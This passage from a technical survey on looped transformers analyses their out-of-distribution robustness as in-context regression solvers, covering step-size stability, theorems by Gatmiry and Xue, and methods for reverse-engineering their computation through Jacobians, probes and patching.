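| True weights multiplied by a constant | Like a shallower model |
| Query orthogonal to the examples | Similar |
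| Query equal to one of the examples | Similar |

In the first three tests, deeper standard models did better than shallower ones, and the looped model matched or beat standard models with up to 20 layers.

The error peak under label noise appears at about 20 examples, where the data only just determine the weights. Least squares then fits the noise exactly, and along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ it multiplies the noise by $1/\lambda$. In the flattest direction of 20 random inputs in 20 dimensions, this factor is almost always above 100. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent multiplies the noise by

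$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t}{\lambda}\le\eta t$$

With a step size of 0.5 and 20 steps, the factor cannot exceed 10. Any solver that stops early therefore has a lower peak, and Bordelon and colleagues likewise describe early stopping as a form of regularization. Early stopping may not fully explain the looped model's lower peak, however. Yang and colleagues found that this peak was more like a 4-layer model's when the looped model had trained with more loops, whereas more steps of the same size would fit more of the noise.

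Yang and colleagues attribute the model's better results on skewed inputs and noisy labels, and its worse results on scaled inputs, to a bias towards simpler solutions. Because such a bias could explain either improvement or harm, it can't be used to predict much unless someone measures the simplicity of the solutions separately. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model emulates an algorithm only on its training distribution and has not learned one that works on all inputs.

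### What a fixed step size predicts

Multiplying the inputs by 3 multiplies every eigenvalue of $S$ by 9. With 40 training examples in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues lie between about 0.09 and 2.9, and the best single step size is 0.67. On the scaled prompts the largest eigenvalue is about 26, so exact gradient descent with this step size would multiply the error in the steepest direction by about −16 on each loop and diverge.

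A block with a smaller step size would fail too. The step size has to stay below 0.1 for the block to be stable on a prompt with a single example, whose squared length is about 20. Even at 0.1, each loop on the scaled 40-example prompts multiplies the error in the steepest direction by −1.6, so the error grows.

For long prompts, Bordelon and colleagues give a formula for this kind of failure. A block trained on inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ learns $A=\Sigma^{-1}$, so on inputs with covariance $\Sigma'$ each loop multiplies the error by $I-\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$. If the new inputs are three times as large as the training inputs, this factor is −8 in every direction. They also rotated the covariance gradually away from the one used in training, and the loss rose for models of every depth, so looping alone does not make a solver robust.

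So Yang and colleagues' scaling test cannot rule out that their block is running gradient descent. Newton's iteration would also fail the test if it started from a fixed multiple of the identity, because its error factors are powers of the same $1-\eta\lambda$.

A fixed step size explains two other results less well. Multiplying the true weights by a constant multiplies every gradient descent estimate by the same constant, so the relative error does not change. An excessive step size therefore cannot explain any rise in a model's relative error when the true weights are scaled.

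The skewed inputs may also be a problem for the explanation, depending on their scale. If the $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/i^2$ and the inputs keep their average squared length of 20, the largest eigenvalue is 12.5, and a step size of 0.67 multiplies the error in that eigenvalue's direction by about −7 per loop. A block that diverged this way would be unlikely to beat the standard model. A step size of 0.1 would be stable, but after 20 loops it would leave about 13% of the squared error on the training distribution, far more than the trained model does. If the skewed test has inputs like these, no fixed step size explains both results, and the block must adapt to the prompt in some way.

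A GPT-2 layer also normalises the state before its attention and feed-forward parts. This limits how much one loop can change the state, so errors cannot grow exponentially the way they do in linear attention.

### Training covariances that reach the steep end

In their paper on depth and looping, Gatmiry and colleagues study test covariances that stay within the range used in training but follow a different distribution. They use restricted linear attention on noiseless prompts, with all eigenvalues of $S$ between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$. As before, always answering zero gives a loss of $d$.

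Their guarantee for looped models needs training data that are steep often enough in every direction. They call a distribution of covariances $(\epsilon,\delta)$ right-spread-out if, for every fixed unit vector $v$,

$$\Pr\big(v^\top S\,v\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\lambda_{\max}\big)\ \ge\ \epsilon$$

For example, let $S=sI$, with $s$ equally likely to be any of nine evenly spaced values from 1 to 8. With probability 1/9, $s=8$ and $S$ is steep in every direction, so the distribution is $(1/9,\,0)$ right-spread-out.

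The condition is much harder to meet when each covariance has only one steep direction. In 20 dimensions, if $\lambda_{\max}$ is much larger than the other eigenvalues and the steep direction is randomly oriented, $v^\top Sv$ comes within 10% of $\lambda_{\max}$ in fewer than one in a billion prompts. If all training prompts share one covariance with unequal eigenvalues, as in Bordelon and colleagues' example, the flat directions are flat in every prompt, so $\epsilon$ is zero for small $\delta$.

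### How a standard model can fit and still fail

As with Chebyshev steps, a stack multiplies the error along an eigenvector by a polynomial in its eigenvalue $\lambda$, with one root for each of the $L$ layers. If the training data contain only $L$ isotropic covariances, each with a single eigenvalue, the stack can place a root at each eigenvalue and reach zero loss without learning to solve problems with eigenvalues in between. A looped model with step size $a$ has the polynomial $(1-a\lambda)^L$, whose roots are all at $1/a$, so it can reach zero error on at most one of these covariances.

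The models have four layers or four loops, and their training covariances are $sI$, where $s$ is 1, 1.5, 2 or 10 equally often. The table shows the share of the initial squared error that remains when each model's training loss is at its minimum. The looped model's best step size is about 0.167.

| $s$ | In the training data? | Four layers | Four loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.23 |
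| 1.5 | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | No | 49 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 9 | No | 196 | 0.004 |
| 10 | Yes | 0 | 0.04 |

The stack fits the training data perfectly and fails badly at 5 and 9. The looped model is more robust but fits the training data less closely, and this gap shrinks with more loops. With 20 loops, its average training error is about 0.01% of the initial squared error.

Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem on standard models generalises this example to ranges with $\lambda_{\max}\ge10\lambda_{\min}$. It places $L-1$ training covariances between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $2\lambda_{\min}$ and one at $\lambda_{\max}$, which makes the distribution $(1/L,\,0)$ right-spread-out. Suppose that a share $q$ of test prompts has all its eigenvalues between $8\lambda_{\min}$ and $(1-\delta')\lambda_{\max}$. On these prompts each of the $L-1$ early roots contributes a factor of at least 3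 in size, and the last root contributes at least $\delta'$. The loss is therefore at least

$$q\,d\,\delta'^2\,9^{L-1}$$

(The theorem as printed has $\delta'$ in place of $\delta'^2$, but the proof gives the square.)

With ten layers, ten dimensions and $\delta'=0.5$, about one such prompt in a hundred million is enough to raise the average loss to 10, the same as for always answering zero. The model would still answer almost all prompts correctly, and the average is high only because the errors on the rare ones are enormous. The shift is tiny only in the number of prompts it affects, because the covariances of those prompts are far from any in the training data.

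The theorem shows that a fragile global minimum exists. When the training covariances are isotropic, every stack with zero training loss makes the same errors on other isotropic prompts, because only one polynomial of degree $L$ equals 1 at zero and vanishes at $L$ given points.

Training may not reach such a minimum. In the four-covariance example, layers that start with equal step sizes would keep them equal under idealised training, as in Bordelon and colleagues' result on untied layers, so the stack would end up as robust as the looped model. Ordinary random initialization breaks this symmetry, so the outcome has to be measured.

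### How far the looped guarantee reaches

For looped models, Gatmiry and colleagues consider the matrix $A$ with the lowest training loss among those whose eigenvalues lie between $1/\lambda_{\max}$ and $1/\lambda_{\min}$. If the training distribution is $(\epsilon,\delta)$ right-spread-out, one may choose any $\epsilon'\le\epsilon$ and set

$$\delta'=\delta+\frac{2\ln(d/\epsilon')}{L}$$

For every test distribution with eigenvalues between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $(1-\delta')\lambda_{\max}$, the loss is then at most

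$$\max\left(\epsilon',\ d\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)^{2L}\right)$$

(The printed theorem takes the smaller of the two terms and omits both the factor $d$ and the 2 in $\delta'$. The steps of the proof support the version given here.)

The upper limit on the test eigenvalues follows from the earlier argument that training with many loops keeps the steps small enough for steep tasks. The lower limit on the eigenvalues of $A$ ensures that every loop makes some progress along flat directions.

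Consider the nine isotropic covariances from 1 to 8 in ten dimensions, with 20 loops. Here $\epsilon=1/9$ and $\delta=0$, and choosing $\epsilon'=\epsilon$ gives

$$\delta'=\frac{2\ln 90}{20}=0.45$$

The guarantee covers test covariances with eigenvalues from 1 to 4.4 and limits the loss to 0.11, compared with 10 for always predicting zero. With 100 loops, the upper eigenvalue limit rises to 7.3. With ten loops, $\delta'$ is 0.9 and the guarantee covers no test covariances.

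The actual block does better than the theorem guarantees. The earlier bound $|f|\le(d/\epsilon)^{1/(2L)}$ on error factors equals 1.12 for 20 loops, so no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds $2.12/8=0.265$, which ensures stability for $s$ up to 7.5. Minimising the loss directly gives $A=0.218I$, which is stable up to $s=9.2$ and has a loss below 0.001 for all $s$ between 1 and 8. The theorem therefore correctly predicts that the looped optimum works across nearly the whole range, but its bounds are loose for moderate $L$.

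### Training on two, five or nine covariances

Gatmiry and colleagues tested the comparison in the same setup as their depth experiments, with ten-dimensional inputs and 20 examples per prompt. The training covariances were $sI$, with two, five or nine values of $s$ spaced evenly from 1 to 8. At test time, $s$ came from windows extending up to 0.5 on either side of those values.

The looped model was more robust than the standard model in all three settings. The gap was largest with two training covariances, and with more than two the looped model reportedly became perfectly robust.

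This test is milder than the one described in the theorem on standard models. With two training values, the test windows cover only 0.5 to 1.5 and 7.5 to 8.5, leaving out the middle of the range, where a fragile model would make its largest errors. With nine values, the windows overlap and cover everything from 0.5 to 8.5. The lowest and highest test values fall slightly outside the training range, where the guarantee for looped models does not apply.

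Because the prompts are finite, their sample covariances also differ from the true ones. If the 20 inputs are Gaussian with covariance $sI$, as is usual in this setup, the eigenvalues of a prompt's sample covariance typically range from about 0.1 to almost 3 times $s$. They don't fall on a fixed set of points where a stack could place its roots. This should make it harder for the standard model to fit each training covariance separately, so the experiment supports the direction of the theory but not its exponential rate. Testing values of $s$ near 4.5 after training only on 1 and 8 would check the theory more directly, preferably with long prompts and several depths.

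### Training with more loops than the loss requires

A looped model can also fit its training data without running a general solver, and training with more loops can correct this. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, prove this for a linear-attention model that outputs the regression weights. They describe the model as appending each new estimate to its input, but note that it can equally be written as a looped transformer.

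The prompts are infinitely long and have covariance $\gamma I$, where $\gamma$ is one of two values, $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$, with equal probability. The block has two trainable matrices, $V$ and $W$, and updates its estimate by

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+V\left(SWw_t-\tfrac1n Xy\right),\qquad w_0=0$$

The model performs gradient descent on every prompt only if $W=I$ and $V=-\eta I$. To simplify the analysis, Xue and colleagues restrict $V$ and $W$ to symmetric matrices with the same eigenvectors.

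For any even number of training loops $L$, the best block has zero training loss. Let $a$ be the mean of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and let $b$ be half their difference. The unique solution is

$$W=cI,\qquad V=-\frac{1}{ac}I,\qquad c=1-\left(\frac ba\right)^L$$

Since $c$ is below 1, this is not quite gradient descent. The update has its fixed point at $w^*/c$, which overshoots the true weights, and after $L$ loops the estimate is

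$$w_L=\frac{1-(1-\gamma/a)^L}{c}\,w^*$$

On the two training covariances, $1-\gamma/a$ equals $\pm b/a$, so the numerator is exactly $c$ and the estimate is exact. The block has not converged, but it is heading for a target that is too far away, and the two errors cancel at loop $L$. On any other covariance the cancellation generally fails. (With an odd number of loops the two signs spoil it, so zero training loss is impossible.)

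With more training loops, less error remains to be cancelled, and $c$ approaches 1. The table shows the squared error as a fraction of its initial value for $\gamma_1=1$ and $\gamma_2=3$.

| Training loops | Fixed point, relative to $w^*$ | Error at $\gamma=1$ or 3 | At $\gamma=2$ | At $\gamma=0.5$ | At $\gamma=5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.073 | 28 |
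| 10 | 1.001 | 0 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0031 | 3,300 |

The training error is zero in every row, so it doesn't reflect the improvement at 2 and 0.5. A researcher who chose the fewest loops that fit the training data would choose two and get a block that is wrong almost everywhere else. Yang and colleagues' rule of choosing the smallest $L$ that remains stable is safer, because running the two-loop block for longer would show that it settles on weights 33% too large.

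Xue and colleagues' theorem covers test values of $\gamma$ between 0 and $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$. The upper limit is again the stability condition, because the block's effective step size is $1/a$ and $\gamma/a$ must stay below 2. Beyond this limit, training with more loops makes the results worse, as the last column shows.

They saw a similar pattern in looped transformers trained on another task. The task is to start at the last symbol in a sequence, jump to the position just after that symbol's most recent earlier occurrence, make four such jumps in total, and output the symbol at the final position. Training used only sequences in which the visited positions added up to an even number, and testing also used odd sums. Averaged over eight training runs, accuracy on even sums reached nearly 100% with about two loops, while accuracy on odd sums kept improving up to about 44 loops.

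This suggests that the effect extends beyond the linear model, though the task has little in common with regression. Xue and colleagues caution that some shortcuts may persist no matter how many loops are used, in which case longer training runs would not help.

### Weights outside the training span

A model that is robust to new covariances can still do poorly on new kinds of true weights. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied a single linear attention layer whose training prompts had true weights from a few low-dimensional subspaces. The trained layer worked for weights anywhere in the combined span of those subspaces, including combinations that never occurred in training. For weights outside the span, the error grew with their angle to it.

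Looping would not remove this limit if training gave $A$ no component along the missing directions, because each loop would leave the error in those directions unchanged. If the true weights were at 30 degrees to the span, a quarter of their squared length would remain unlearned after any number of loops. Yang and colleagues' training weights point in all directions, so this problem does not arise in their tests.

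### Inside and outside the training range

The guarantee for looped models is compatible with the scaling failure that Yang and colleagues report, because the two concern different parts of the eigenvalue range. The guarantee covers eigenvalues up to slightly below the largest in training. Multiplying the inputs by 3 multiplies the eigenvalues by 9, which puts the largest well above that limit. A fixed step size is then too large, and each further loop adds to the error.

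The comparison with standard models is harder to reconcile with the theory. In linear attention, a deeper stack computes a polynomial of higher degree, which grows faster outside the training range, so deeper models should do worse on scaled inputs. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, the looped model performed similarly to a 4-layer model at a scale of 2 and worse than the 12-layer model at a scale of 3, which suggests that depth helped. The theory omits softmax and normalization, which probably matter here.

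Training on a wider range of scales should move the limit. If the inputs' scale varied from 1 to 3 in training, a plain gradient descent block could learn a step size that is safe at every scale in that range. It would converge more slowly, though, because the range of eigenvalues would be nine times as wide. Reducing the error in the slowest direction by 90% would take about 350 loops instead of 39.

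Some looped solvers avoid the problem through normalization. Zhang and Cao's softmax layer for logistic regression moves its estimate by a weighted average of the examples, so a step can't be much larger than the inputs. When they looped the trained layer on several shifted input distributions, its estimates stayed close to those of normalized gradient descent on all of them. Larger eigenvalues speed up convergence in Wu and colleagues' block for principal components. If both eigenvalues in the earlier example with $\rho=1$ were nine times as large, each loop would multiply the ratio of the second component to the first by 0.51 instead of 0.6.

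Running Yang and colleagues' block for extra loops at several input scales would show whether a fixed step size causes its errors. A fixed step size is too small but still stable for inputs a third of their usual size, so about nine times as many loops should restore the usual accuracy. Extra loops should never help with inputs three times their usual size. If the block failed at both scales no matter how long it ran, something other than its step size would have to be the cause.

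## What does looping make easier to reverse-engineer?

Reverse-engineering a looped transformer means trying to derive its computation from the trained weights and the states they produce. Rescaling the inputs or running extra loops instead tests a guess about the algorithm by observing the network's outputs. Looping should make reverse-engineering easier, because there are fewer weights to explain and mathematicians understand repeated maps well. How much easier depends on the type of attention, the training loss, and whether the block does the same thing at every loop.

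### One set of weights

Yang and colleagues' looped transformer applies the same block in every loop, so a correct account of what that block does to every state it can receive would cover all loops, including those beyond the training range. Their standard transformer has twelve layers with separate weights, so each layer needs its own account, and the twelve accounts would not cover an additional layer.

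Looping divides the number of weights by $L$, but it may leave just as many different behaviours to explain, because the same block receives the states from every loop. In an ordinary stack, layer 5 only receives the output of layer 4, so a researcher can describe its behaviour on those inputs alone. A looped block may treat states from early loops differently from those from late loops, as the hand-built looped computer does.

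Interpretability researchers often trace a computation to one layer, then test the claim by editing that layer's weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that this fails in a looped model, because every loop uses the same weights. Halving the preconditioner $A$ to shorten the fifth gradient step, for example, would shorten all twenty. To change a single step, one has to edit the state at a chosen loop and position instead.

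### A single matrix in the linear case

With restricted linear attention, one matrix, $A$, describes the looped model. In 20 dimensions, it has 400 entries. $A$ and the covariance $S$ of a prompt determine the error after every loop and whether the loops converge.

A stack of separate gradient descent layers is harder to reverse-engineer than a looped block, even when each layer's preconditioner is only a multiple of the identity, so that the layers differ only in step size. The stack's final prediction depends on the step sizes but not on their order. For example, step sizes of 1.39 and 0.56 give the same final prediction as 0.56 and 1.39, although the intermediate predictions differ. One therefore can't tell from the final predictions which step size each layer uses. A looped block uses the same step size on every pass, so its final predictions on enough different prompts also determine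 its intermediate predictions.

The power-method block of Wu and colleagues is just as easy to interpret, because the product of two learned numbers, $w$ and $v$, sets its speed. In one experiment, they trained a single layer, saved it after 100, 300 and 2,000 training steps, and looped each copy up to 25 times on a test prompt. On a logarithmic axis, each copy's error curve was nearly a straight line, as expected from a method that shrinks the error by a constant factor with each loop. A strict check would be to predict each line's slope from $wv$ and compare it with the measured slope.

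Theory also predicted which weights would grow in Zhang and Cao's logistic regression layer, so its weight heatmaps are readable too. Nobody has such a prediction for a full GPT-2 layer.

### One readout for many loops

In a standard model, the output map is trained only on the last layer. Fu and colleagues therefore had to train a new readout for every layer, and a new readout can pick up information that the model never uses. Yang and colleagues' looped model applies the same output map at every loop and is trained on its predictions at loops 6 to 20, so we can read the model's own prediction at each of those loops without training a new readout.

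However, the loss does not cover the first five loops, where the candidate solvers differ most. A poor prediction at loop 3 could mean that the block has made little progress, or that it holds a good estimate in a form the readout cannot yet use.

This advantage comes from the training loss, not from the loop itself. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, the loss covers one chosen loop, so training does not directly make the readout suitable for any other loop. An unlooped stack would offer much the same advantage if it were trained with a loss on several layers through a shared output map.

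### Eigenvalues and convergence rates

Near a fixed point, each loop multiplies the deviation from that point by the same Jacobian $J$, so $k$ more loops multiply it by $J^k$. The eigenvalues of $J therefore describe how the deviation grows or shrinks over all later loops.

In a stack, each layer has its own Jacobian. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures these in standard language models such as Llama 3.1 8B. About 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobians come in complex pairs, which means that the layers rotate the state as well as stretch it. But the eigenvalues of separate layers don't determine their combined effect:

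$$\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Both matrices on the left have only zero eigenvalues, yet their product has an eigenvalue of 4. This cannot happen when a matrix is multiplied by itself, so looping makes the model easier to reverse-engineer here.

For regression, the eigenvalues could help identify the solver. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives real eigenvalues $1-\eta\lambda$, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $S$. Well-tuned momentum with coefficient $\mu$ gives complex pairs of magnitude $\sqrt\mu$. Newton's iteration gives eigenvalues of zero because it squares the error at each step.

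Momentum belongs among the candidate algorithms because training can produce it. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) trains linear attention with chain of thought, first on the steps of gradient descent and then only on the true regression weights. In the second stage, the model moves from gradient descent to heavy-ball momentum, which converges faster.

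The spectral radius alone can give a wrong idea of how fast a looped model converges. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the state of the linear-attention construction holds 861 numbers. The block's Jacobian has 841 eigenvalues equal to 1, mostly because the block copies the inputs unchanged, and only the other 20 describe the solver. According to Labovich, a spectral radius of exactly 1 means that convergence is slower than exponential, but the construction's predictions converge exponentially because the directions with eigenvalue 1 only store data.

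In Yang and colleagues' model, the state has 81 positions with 256 numbers each, so the full Jacobian has 430 million entries. Because attention is causal, each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are those of 81 separate 256 × 256 blocks, which are manageable. Only two positions, the last label's and the query's, have access to all 40 examples. If the model runs gradient descent on all of them, the 20 eigenvalues $1-\eta\lambda$ should appear in one of the blocks for those two positions and move as predicted when the examples change.

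The model's input injection has a further consequence. *Parcae* (2026), which introduces a looped language model of that name, examines blocks that add the prompt and normalise only the inputs to attention and the feed-forward layer. Such a block computes

$$Y_{t+1}=Y_t+P+R(Y_t+P)$$

where $R$ is the joint contribution of attention and the feed-forward layer. Without $R$, every eigenvalue would be 1, so any contraction has to come from the nonlinear part. At a fixed point, moreover, $R$ must equal $-P$. In such a block, much of what the layers compute at late loops would serve only to cancel the newly added prompt. (A final normalization after the layer would change this.)

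### Softmax, feed-forward layers and a wide state

Softmax attention can imitate linear attention, but in a form that is harder to recognise. If the match scores $s_i$ are small, a head's output is approximately

$$\bar v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,(s_i-\bar s)$$

where bars denote averages over the prompt. If a second head has scores of opposite sign and the model subtracts its output, $\bar v$ cancels and twice the sum remains. This is linear attention with centred scores. A trained block could therefore take a gradient step with two heads although neither performs one alone.

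*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that even a single softmax head with hand-set weights performs one gradient step when the prompt is long enough. In its experiments, the match was nearly exact with a few hundred examples. Yang and colleagues' prompts have only 40, and softmax weighting may make the effective number smaller still. If the scores are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of $ne^{-\sigma^2}$ examples. For $n=40$, this is about 15 when $\sigma^2=1$ and less than one when $\sigma^2=4$, so a single example can dominate. Measuring the spread of scores in the trained heads would show whether the linear approximation applies.

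Plain gradient descent doesn't need the feed-forward layer, but the constructions for momentum and Newton's iteration do. In a trained block, the feed-forward layer might also adjust the step size or correct the imprecise products that softmax attention computes. Replacing the layer's output with its average would show how much the predictions depend on the layer, but not what it contributes.

The width of the state leaves open where the solver's estimate is and what form it takes. We know the directions in which the data enter and the prediction leaves, because both maps are linear. In between, the block could store the weight estimate $w_t$ in any 20 of the 256 dimensions, or not store it at all. It could transform the query instead, starting from $v_0=x_q$:

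$$v_{t+1}=v_t-SAv_t,\qquad \hat y_{t+1}=\hat y_t+\frac1n\,(Xy)^\top A\,v_t$$

These predictions exactly match those of gradient descent, and the Jacobian has the same 20 informative eigenvalues. But a probe for $w_t$ at the query's position could fail, because the state there contains only the transformed query and the running prediction.

### Hops through a permutation

Researchers have already been able to study what a model computes inside the loop on tasks with discrete intermediate answers. In *Inside the Loop*, the prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops from 1 to 15. The model must name the node where the walk ends. The loss applies only after the last loop and never to the intermediate nodes.

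The researchers trained linear probes to find each intermediate node in the state just before the answer. They counted a node as found if the probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate than a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The table gives results for eight-hop walks.

| Layers in the block | Loops | Progress of the walk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three training runs, finished by loop 12 |
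| 4 | 8 | About one hop per loop in all three runs, with a slow start and two hops in a later loop |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per loop in both runs |

All three models apply 32 layers in total, so those with fewer loops have more layers in each block. Each model completes roughly one hop for every three or four layers. The paper concludes that a model fits more hops into each loop when loops are scarce, but the larger blocks could also explain this. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the number of loops matters, because they varied it without changing the size of the block.

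In the remaining run of the two-layer model, the answer appeared by loop 10, although the probes never detected hops 2 to 7. The model's own readout was even less reliable and showed every hop in only one run for each number of loops. So even when the intermediate answers are known, a failed readout doesn't prove that a step is missing.

A standard 32-layer model that solved the task was harder to follow than the looped model. On four-hop walks, the probes detected only the start node in the first 25 layers, then all the other nodes between layers 26 and 30. When the researchers added a loss at three intermediate layers, the nodes appeared more gradually, as they did in the looped model without this extra supervision.

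To test whether the four-layer model uses these states, the researchers ran it on two prompts with the same cycle but different start nodes. After a given loop, they copied the state around the answer from one forward pass into the other. In two of three training runs, the model always finished the copied walk if they copied the state after loop 2 or later. In the third, it always did so only if they copied the state after loop 6 or later.

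The answer therefore depends on the copied state, but that state might contain only the other start node, not the walk's progress. A stricter test copies the state from a prompt with the same start node but a different cycle. A model that walks step by step should continue from the copied node along the new cycle. Only one of five training runs did so, and no run with the two-layer block did. So there is stronger evidence that intermediate nodes appear in order than that the model uses each one to find the next.

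On each loop, the block also receives a learned vector that encodes the loop number. Yang and colleagues' regression model has no such vector.

### One block at two speeds

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* investigates why one block can advance one node per loop on some graphs and two on others. In its main experiment, a two-layer block learned to follow eight links in six loops, trained with a loss on the final answer only. The researchers then froze the block and trained small linear maps to change the state before one extra loop. One map was trained to make that loop advance one node, and another to make it advance two.

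On new graphs, the extra loop reached the next node in 48.2% of cases without a map and 99.6% with the one-node map. With the two-node map, it reached the node two ahead in 98.2% of cases. The block's weights were the same each time, so the altered state alone determined how far the loop moved.

A further test swapped attention patterns between the two kinds of run but left the values unchanged. With patterns from the two-node runs, the one-node runs gave the two-node answer in 65.9% of cases, up from 0.1%. The reverse swap raised one-node answers in the two-node runs from 0.5% to 78.5%. Where the block attends therefore explains much of the difference in speed.

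These experiments show what the block can do, but a trained map may create states that never arise naturally. The researchers also chose the three blocks in the swapping experiment because their readouts had already shown both speeds. A comparison of five pairs of blocks partly addresses the first concern. One block in each pair trained with a target for every loop, the other only on the final answer. The maps worked differently on the two kinds:

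| Training of the block | One node, with a map | Two nodes, with a map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A target for every loop | 100% | 13.2% |
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |

So the maps rely on steps the block has already learned. Supervising every loop also made one-node steps much more dominant, which would simplify the explanation.

A regression block could vary its step size in a similar way. For example, it could use exact line search, a standard rule that computes each step size from the current gradient $g$ as $g^\top g/(g^\top Sg)$. On the two-point prompt with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first step size is 0.52 and the second is 1.70. Both come from the same rule, but someone fitting a constant step size to the block would wrongly conclude that it changes its method between loops.

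### A test procedure for regression

Nobody appears to have published a circuit-level study of a looped softmax regression model, one that traces the update through particular heads and feed-forward units. The closest work is *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), which analyses the attention circuits of non-looped multi-head softmax models trained on this task. Work on linear attention and on discrete tasks suggests what a convincing study would do.

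Reverse-engineering a looped transformer would start by measuring its predictions after every loop, on prompts whose covariance has chosen eigenvalues. If $V$ is orthogonal and $U$ has orthonormal columns, the covariance of the inputs $X=\sqrt n\,V\Lambda^{1/2}U^\top$ has exactly the eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. A weight vector fitted to the predictions then shows how much of the error remains along each eigenvector.

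Next, one would fit the rival solvers on some prompts and test them on others. The table shows how their predictions differ when Newton's iteration starts from $\eta I$.

| | Gradient descent | Momentum | Newton's iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error left after $t$ loops | $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ | Oscillates while shrinking roughly like $\mu^{t/2}$ | $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2^t}$ |
| Informative Jacobian eigenvalues | $1-\eta\lambda$ | Complex pairs of size $\sqrt\mu$ | 0 |
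| After a change to the weight estimate alone | The change fades by $1-\eta\lambda$ per loop | The change fades with oscillation | The next loop removes it |
| Diverges when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds | 2 | $2(1+\mu)$ | 2 |

In all three solvers, the error remaining along a direction depends on that direction's own eigenvalue. We can test whether the looped block works the same way by comparing two prompts that share one eigenvalue but differ in the others. If the error remaining along the direction with the shared eigenvalue differs between the prompts, the block adapts its coefficients to the whole prompt, as line search does.

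Patching would then show whether the block uses the estimate. The experiment would run the model on two prompts with the same inputs and query but different labels, and after a few loops copy the state at the last two positions from one run into the other. In the permutation task, the model finished the copied walk. A regression solver that rereads the labels at every loop should instead return to the answer for the prompt whose labels it is still reading, at the rate in the table.

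A solver that stores residuals would behave differently. If we add 0.5 to the residual at (1, 0) after one loop in the two-point example, the effect on later loops is the same as changing the label, so the prediction settles at 2.5 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in models that compute running products. One model repaired altered values almost completely, with average damage of 0.02, while in three others the damage was between 0.95 and 0.99.

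Xue and colleagues proved that a block can fit its training covariances perfectly without running a general solver, so the test prompts should also include covariances with eigenvalues that training did not cover.

Finally, the fitted solver should predict where the model fails. On typical 40-example prompts, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 becomes unstable when the inputs are more than 2.6 times their usual size. With a step size of 0.67, the threshold is 1.01 times.

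We can test this explanation further by repairing the failure. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) studies looped models that oscillate around a fixed point on some inputs and proves that damping can stabilise them. A damped loop moves the state only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the block's output, so the fixed points stay the same and a Jacobian eigenvalue $j$ becomes

$$1-\alpha(1-j)$$

If every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, damping with a small enough $\alpha$ makes the fixed point stable. A gradient step that is too large meets this condition because its eigenvalue is below −1. On inputs three times their usual size, a step size of 0.67 gives an eigenvalue of about −16, and damping with $\alpha=0.1$ changes it to about −0.7. A block that fails only because its step is too large should then recover, though it would need about 40 loops to reduce the error in the slowest direction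 by 90%. If damping doesn't help, the step size is probably not the only problem.

### Looped language models

Several papers describe the loops of language models as optimization, but in a different sense. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, treat the state $y$ as a set of weights and the block's output $t=F(y)$ as a target. With $t$ held fixed, the objective $-y^\top t$ has gradient $-t$. One gradient step of size 1, with weight decay of 1, then gives

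$$y\leftarrow(1-1)\,y+t=F(y)$$

This is the ordinary loop. The derivation works for any function $F$, including one that doubles the state every time and never converges, so it is not evidence that a trained block minimises a regression loss or any other loss defined in advance.

Results from Huang, Jiang and colleagues support using the framework to guide architecture design. They used it to change how two existing models, Parcae and HyperLoop, write the block's output back into the state, which lowered the training loss and improved average accuracy on commonsense questions. They also designed a new update, OperLoop, with an adaptive step size and explicit weight decay. For the same training compute, OperLoop had better average results on generative tasks than the models they compared it with.

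*Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) similarly rewrites the loops of a one-layer model as gradient steps on an energy function at each position. Each position's function depends on the states of other positions, which also change at every loop, so the steps are not guaranteed to reduce any one fixed quantity.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four trained models (Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops) on 256 school maths problems and compared each state with the state after 128 loops. All except Ouro quickly approached a fixed point. Each layer within the block settled at its own point, so the state kept repeating the same cycle, as did the attention patterns.

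They also trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, using a single number $\rho$ to set how much of the state carries over between loops. With $\rho=0.25$, the model's predictions and attention stayed stable up to 128 loops. With $\rho=1$, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. This supports using eigenvalues to predict stability, but it doesn't identify an algorithm.

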